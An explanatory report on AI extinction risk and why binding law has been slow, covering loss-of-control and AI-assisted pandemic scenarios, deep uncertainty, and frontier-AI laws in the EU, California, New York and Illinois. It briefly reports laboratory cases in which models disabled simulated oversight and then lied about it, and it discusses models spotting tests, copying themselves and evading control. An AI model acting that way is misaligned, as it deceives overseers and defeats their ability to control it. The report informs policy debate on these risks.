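# AI extinction risk and the law: why binding rules have been slow, and whether to act before the risk is measured

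## What it means to legislate on a risk nobody can yet measure

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Since 2023, many of the best-known AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems have said publicly that they take this risk seriously. Legislators have done little about it through binding rules, meaning rules that a court or public authority can enforce, and by early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no federal law on the subject. Politics and the slow pace of lawmaking explain part of this. Another reason is that legislators usually want to know roughly how large a danger is before they restrict an industry to prevent it, and nobody can tell them how large this one is.

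Extinction risk is easily confused with two related terms. Many writers use the term "existential risk", which also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Most statutes deal with the wider category of catastrophic risk, which they usually define by a number of deaths or an amount of damage far short of extinction.

### The warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press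 Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Two months before the statement, Elon Musk and others had signed a letter seeking a pause in AI development, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The newspaper also asked in its headline whether the new statement was a marketing ploy.

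The sentence contains no probability, date, account of how extinction would come about, or proposal for a law. These omissions made it easy for people who disagreed on all four to sign together, but left legislators with little to work from.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a much more specific demand: a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that such development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to extinction.

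AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. By mid-2026 there were more than 71,000. The Future of Life Institute listed among them eight Nobel laureates, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice. The signatures are good evidence of how widely people share the worry, but hardly any evidence of how large the danger is.

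In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. The post set off a political reaction (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders gave a speech asking Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026).

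### How AI is supposed to cause extinction

The argument for extinction risk involves two main scenarios. People could lose control of an AI system, or they could keep control and use it to kill, above all with an engineered disease.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) break the first route into parts in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts. Three conditions would have to hold together:

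1. The system has the necessary capabilities. It can hide what it is doing from its overseers, carry out long plans without help and defeat attempts to shut it down.
2. The system tends to use those capabilities against human intentions. Nobody has to design it that way. Developers train a model by rewarding measurable results, and what they reward may differ from what they want. A model can also draw the wrong lesson from good training. In one experiment researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
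3. People deploy the system somewhere that matters, with access to power grids, financial systems or cloud computing, and with permission to run code or move money.

A system that met all three conditions might copy itself to machines its developers do not control. Those who argue that AI could cause human extinction must also explain how this loss of control would lead to everyone's death. They usually say that a system far more capable than people, whose goals do not include human survival, could better achieve those goals by removing people as an obstacle or by taking the resources they live on, and that nobody would be able to stop it.

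There is less evidence for the later steps in this chain. Researchers have seen early forms of the capabilities in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not combine such behaviours well enough, or for long enough, to escape control. That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025 and goes out of date quickly, because the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the same chapter. For the last step, from lost control to extinction, there is mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues say the field still lacks detailed threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a harm would happen.

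The biological route requires fewer assumptions about AI but more about people, because someone would have to want mass death, obtain or design a pathogen, grow it and release it. AI could help with the expertise. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not humans.

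Even with AI's help, an attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Studies have tested whether AI helps people with harmless tasks that resemble weapons work. The earlier ones found little or no effect, and a later one found a substantial effect. None of them provides evidence on whether a pathogen could kill everyone, rather than very many people. That depends on biology and on how isolated communities would fare, so a legislator could accept the danger of an AI-assisted pandemic without accepting that it could cause extinction.

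### Three unknowns, and why car insurance is different

People who argue about "the risk" often fail to distinguish its probability, its severity and its date, all of which are uncertain here. On probability, some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. On severity, the imagined outcomes range from a loss of control that is extremely hard to reverse to extinction. On the date, their report's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau in AI capabilities to a dramatic acceleration.

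Someone can be confident about the probability, date or severity of an AI disaster without being confident about the other two. They may think extinction very likely if superintelligence arrives, for example, yet have no idea whether it will arrive in three years or fifty. For a legislature, the probability affects how burdensome a precaution can reasonably be, and the date affects whether there is time to study the matter first. The severity determines whether legislators can learn from the first disaster. They commonly do with bridges, drugs and aircraft, but after an extinction nobody would be left to amend the law.

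A car insurer, by contrast, can estimate its risk from past claims. If its records show that 5 in every 100 drivers crash in a year, at an average cost of $4,000 per crash, the expected cost per driver is 0.05 × $4,000, or $200, and the insurer charges somewhat more than that. It cannot predict which drivers will crash, but with many thousands of customers, knowing the odds is enough to set a price.

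A legislature can reason about a safety rule in the same manner. If the rule lowers the probability of a harm from *p* to *q*, the harm costs *L* and the rule costs *C*, then on average the rule is worth having when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

For seat belts, officials can estimate every term from accident records. For AI extinction they have no record from which to estimate *p*. They do not know *q* either, because nobody knows how well any given rule would work. And *L* is so large that the answer swings on differences in probability too small for anyone to detect. With eight billion people alive, a rule that cut the probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average; a rule that cut it by one in a hundred would save 80 million. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Whether anyone can estimate the real ones well enough to guide a law is a dispute of its own.)

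Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. A first-of-its-kind technology is the standard case because it has no history of insurance claims. Disagreement about the model matters more for AI. Two insurers who disagree about crash rates can pool their records and converge. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control to differing views of what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, so the experts disagree about the model as well as the probabilities. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject for research.

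Deep uncertainty applies to only some of the risks from AI. Fraud with AI-generated media and AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, so researchers can study real cases. The uncertainty is much greater for extinction, where the evidence consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet foresee its effects, so they don't know what to change. By the time the technology is in wide use and its effects are visible, so many people and firms depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

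AI already shows signs of the second stage. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and cannot recall them afterwards.

Collingridge advised proceeding by trial and error, with decentralised decisions, flexible technologies and small steps, so that people can learn from mistakes while the damage is still small. That works for many technologies, but it assumes that somebody survives the mistake, and those who warn of extinction from AI argue that nobody might.

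The evidence dilemma described by Bengio and colleagues is similar to Collingridge's. AI capabilities change fast, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt, and even entrench, measures that are useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge's problem with regulating late is that the technology has become hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds that the harm may already have happened. The two possible errors are a false alarm, which restricts something harmless, and a missed warning, which leaves something harmful unrestricted.

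Waiting may not be enough to fix the shortage of evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and developers keep much of what they know about their systems private. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy in response.

### What a law could require

Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, but companies need to be able to check whether a law covers their models. Drafters have therefore often used a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

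Two bills before Congress, for example, would restrict AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal safety and review process is running, according to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee when Landes wrote.

A compute threshold is attractive because it uses something developers can count as a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure. But the proxy can become less accurate. Developers have learned to improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers a question, and a threshold set on training doesn't include that computation.

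The Sanders bill is a substantive rule, which limits what developers may build or release. A process rule lets them build but requires them to document their work, test their models, report accidents or admit outside auditors. Companies already do some of this voluntarily. In 2025, twelve published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Such a document becomes binding law only when an authority can enforce it.

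Uncertainty is a bigger obstacle to substantive rules, such as bans, than to testing and reporting requirements. A legislature can impose those requirements without taking a view on the odds of extinction, since the cost is moderate and the information has other uses. But it needs some reason to think the danger is large enough to justify forbidding a product that might cure diseases or earn billions.

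People who accept all of this still disagree about what legislatures should do now. Some would restrict the most dangerous kinds of development immediately, because there may be no chance to recover from a missed warning. Others would wait to impose restrictions until researchers understand the danger better, because laws written before then may restrict the wrong things and be hard to repeal. A third group would pass laws now that require developers to produce evidence about the danger, along with trigger rules, which restrict development only if a danger sign specified in the law appears.

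## What had become law by December 2026 and what remained voluntary

By early December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted binding law on the gravest risks from frontier models. Most of it requires developers to document how they are addressing those risks, and very little of it gives officials the power to stop a developer.

To see how far each law goes, it helps to rank the possible powers over a developer from mildest to strictest:

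1. **Disclosure.** Developers must publish how they manage the risk, and report accidents.
2. **Outside audit.** Someone independent must check what developers disclose.
3. **Power to halt.** An authority can make a developer withdraw a model or keep it off the market.
4. **Licence.** A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model.
5. **Prohibition.** Nobody may build a certain kind of system at all.

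Disclosure and audit are process rules, while halting, licensing and prohibition are substantive ones. Halting and licensing differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. An authority must find something wrong with a model before halting it, whereas a licence applicant must show that the model is acceptable. This difference may well decide the outcome when nobody can measure the risk.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

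California's legislature tried to go well beyond disclosure in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely. The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

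Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He said this might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and convened a group of experts to advise on them.

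Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described the new law as the legislature's "weaker sequel". SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, its duty to withhold unreasonably risky models, its annual audits and its fines tied to training costs.

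SB 53 also lost requirements as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill at one stage required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted text does not require them. A later California Legislature analysis lists more changes: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally.

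SB 53 kept a size threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the kind of test Newsom had criticised a year earlier. But it required less of developers than the earlier bill, which suggests that the burden on them affected the outcome more than the choice of threshold did.

### What developers must disclose

Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above the threshold and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. As the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, such a company must:

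- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about that and how it protects the model's weights from theft;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
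- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, and must publish a much less detailed report at release. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only a large developer can be sued for it.

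California lets each company decide, in its own framework, which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do if it finds one. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its framework, so a promise to withhold a dangerous model becomes enforceable once it is in the document. The company can still remove that promise, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

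New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly weakened. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with legislators. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

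The amended law is still tougher than SB 53 in a few respects. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than SB 53's 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without new legislation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

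Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It covers the same companies, has the same 72-hour deadline as New York and sets the same maximum penalties. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks.

These penalties are small for the largest developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the companies at the frontier. Bad publicity may well deter them more, which is presumably one reason the laws require publication.

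### Whether "catastrophe" includes extinction

All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

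None of the definitions mentions extinction, but it would meet their threshold of more than 50 deaths. They explicitly include loss of control and the biological route to extinction, so on paper a developer's framework has to address both of the main ways AI is supposed to cause it.

The developer makes the assessment, so a company that considers extinction far-fetched can conclude that the risk is not foreseeable or not material, and nobody has the measurements to prove it wrong. The "single incident" requirement also fits an engineered pandemic much better than it fits people gradually handing control to AI systems.

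The reporting rules leave a larger gap because they omit some incidents that harm no one but that someone worried about extinction would want to know about. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed several categories to those that cause actual harm, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Suppose a model copied itself onto outside servers and its developer shut it down before anyone was hurt. The developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

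### Who checks what developers disclose

A company that breaks its framework in private is unlikely to announce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism seems fair to me on audits, though SB 53 does protect whistleblowers.

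 The law does at least forbid materially false statements about a company's compliance.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

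The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The Act gives Illinois no power to decide which models are acceptable. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to US securities law, under which companies disclose information and investors make up their own minds.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, but developers don't have to use the scheme, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 is binding on auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register by January 2029,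 after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. Auditors must meet standards of independence, and the state can remove those who break the rules from the register.

California will regulate AI auditors but won't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, starting a year before California's register has to open. The two states' rules could complement each other if auditors registered in California do the work that Illinois requires.

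### Europe's power to take a model off the market

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. It is the only one of these laws that includes a power to halt. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add other models to the category.

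Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

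Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model is limited because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a model escaped from its developer during training in California, with no European release, the Commission would have little to withdraw. The American state laws are better on this point because they at least require summaries of the risks from internal use.

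The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not name extinction, although extinction would qualify. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

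Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but a company that refuses must still comply and show it by other means. Signatories also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. These evaluators test the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditor examines the company's compliance.

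| Law | Whom it covers | Main demands | Maximum penalty | Extinction and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Commission enforcement since August 2026) | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports; the Commission can seek withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Broad enough for extinction; the Code names loss of control |
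| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Covers extinction only as "more than 50" deaths; names evasion of control |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration and faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
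| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus annual outside audits | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Organisations that assess AI systems; developers may opt in | Standards for independent assessments | None for developers that stay out | Concerns safety risks in general |
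| California AB 1405 (register by January 2029) | AI auditors | Registration and independence | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Concerns auditors' conduct, not a level of harm |

### What remained a promise

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter. The accord seems similar to the Illinois law and covers important companies, but no court or regulator can enforce it directly. If a company copied the accord's commitments into its SB 53 framework, however, California's attorney general could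 enforce them for as long as they remained there.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no bill had appeared by December 2026. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 did not include one, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The AI Security Institute, a well-regarded public body, tests frontier models, but it depends on developers agreeing to give it access.

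### No licence and no ban

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every minute. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and the people to contact, so the state knows whom to call when something goes wrong. This is registration rather than licensing, because neither statute sets a safety test that a company must pass before the state accepts its statement.

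At federal level, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes some national security measures, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot stop Congress from requiring licences by statute, and a later president could revoke it.

None of these jurisdictions had prohibited a kind of frontier model because of what it might become able to do. The EU Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but those bans do not limit how capable a system a company can build. The Sanders bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would impose such a prohibition but had not become law.

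American officials also lack a dedicated power to halt a dangerous frontier model. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to create one. Congress could also preempt, or override, some of the laws that states have enacted. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws.

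## Why the warnings moved few legislators: the political explanations

A political account of the shortage of binding law must explain two facts. Congress passed nothing on extinction or catastrophic risk between the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 and early December 2026. In the same period, California, New York and Illinois passed disclosure laws, although their legislators knew no more about the odds than members of Congress.

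Commentators usually offer some mixture of six explanations: nobody has died yet, the companies that would bear the costs are rich and organised, the president is opposed, experts disagree, nearer problems take up attention, and voters have cared more about other things. Which explanation is right affects what would move legislators. If they are waiting for victims, a disaster would move them but a new president would not, and the reverse is true if the president is the obstacle.

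### No victims yet

Legislatures often act after a harm that everyone can see. If a law prevented extinction, nobody would see the harm it averted or be able to point to the people it saved, so legislators who angered an industry to pass it would get little credit. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot vote.

Future people's lack of votes explains legislators' inaction mainly if legislators think the danger is distant or negligible. Extinction would also kill every living voter, so a legislator who expected it within a few years would have ordinary electoral reasons to act. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, talks as if the danger is distant or negligible. In September 2026 he told reporters that President Trump's message was "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax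 Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. That could be true even if the risk over thirty years were very high, but ten years is already a long way off for House members, who face re-election every two years.

Legislators who want rules for frontier models look for victims to talk about. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored HB 286, a bill much like California's SB 53. In the floor debate he told colleagues about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used an AI chatbot to learn how to end his life (UPR, *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, 2026). The story was relevant because the bill included child-protection duties. The other half of the bill dealt with mass casualties, but Fiefia evidently thought a single suicide was the better argument.

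HB 286 failed anyway, so a victim was not enough. California, New York and Illinois had no AI catastrophe to respond to when they passed their laws, so a victim was not strictly necessary either. Visible harm may do more to explain how strict a rule people will accept. In November 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. One of them banned data center construction in Ohio outright. That is a substantive rule of a kind no American legislature had come near imposing on the models themselves, and people voted for it over water, noise and electricity bills. (Voters passed these measures directly, so they are better evidence about the public than about legislators.)

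### Who would pay, and who would benefit

The costs of a frontier AI law fall on a few companies, which know what they stand to lose. The benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of disaster, is spread over everybody, and no single person gains enough to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile. If this explains the lack of binding rules, the industry should be spending heavily to oppose them, and the rules that pass should be cheap to comply with.

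Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the leading clients (Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*). The specialist AI companies started with smaller lobbying budgets but are catching up. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a quarterly record for the company (Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026)). Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, though that covered issues from privacy to trade as well as AI (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025)).

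It is harder to establish whether the money is spent opposing rules, because lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised but not what it wanted. Anthropic, which has called for more regulation, spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $3.8 million for OpenAI. These figures combine the half-year totals that the technology site Golem published with the third-quarter figures.

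Election spending by concentrated interests shows the split more clearly. In August 2025 executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour faster deployment of AI and a single national framework in place of differing state rules. The network reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Nearly all of it came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

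A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its main organisation raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit arm from spending the company's gifts on elections, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

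CNBC added up both camps' spending on federal candidates to 20 October 2026, and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relayed the figures:

| Camp | Primaries | General election | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | about $26 million | about $8 million | about $34 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million | $39 million |

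In the elections, the groups asking for more safety rules slightly outspent their opponents, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has complained that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability.

More than a quarter of the money went on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. A Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him and warned in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026)). An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%.

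A super PAC can affect legislation without winning many races, so the money spent on each side may not have cancelled out. The model is Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry that spent more than $133 million in the 2024 elections, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*. Its advertisements never mentioned crypto, but they attacked the industry's opponents and supported its allies, so other politicians could see the risk of opposing it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argues that Leading the Future likewise tried to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). If she is right, the effect would be hard to document, because no filing records the bills that lawmakers decided not to introduce.

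The election results only modestly support this. Of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed when CNBC counted, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face theirs. In November, however, most of its riskier candidates lost. When Sledge analysed the industry networks' direct spending in late October, only 5% of it had gone to contested general-election races, which suggests that the networks preferred likely winners and perhaps feared the association would hurt. Sponsoring a frontier AI bill did not end the careers of Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in Congress, or Fiefia, who moved up to the Utah Senate.

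The second expectation, that only cheap rules survive, fits what happened in California and New York, where the costliest provisions were dropped before the laws were final. But uncertainty about the risk would produce the same pattern, because legislators who can't tell how large a danger is will also hesitate over the expensive provisions first. We therefore can't tell from the texts of the laws which explanation is right.

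### The president's opposition

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sets out to replace state AI laws with one "minimally burdensome" national standard. Its main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with foreign rivals. As the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records, it directs officials to use several kinds of pressure:

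- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must identify "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.
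- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state ones.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a federal statute preempting state laws that conflict with the order. The draft may not override child-safety laws.

The order cannot displace a state law. Only Congress, a court or an agency acting under a statute can do that. But the order gives a state something to lose, and its fourth item targets the kind of disclosure that California, New York and Illinois require.

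Utah is an example of what the administration could do with less formal methods. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 had almost the same size and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have required large developers to publish a child-protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and minors might use them. A House committee endorsed the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026.

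On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It said the office was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gave no legal argument and asked for no amendment. The bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked (KUER (2026)). HB 286 never got a final vote in the House, and on 6 March Utah's legislature filed it among the bills not passed.

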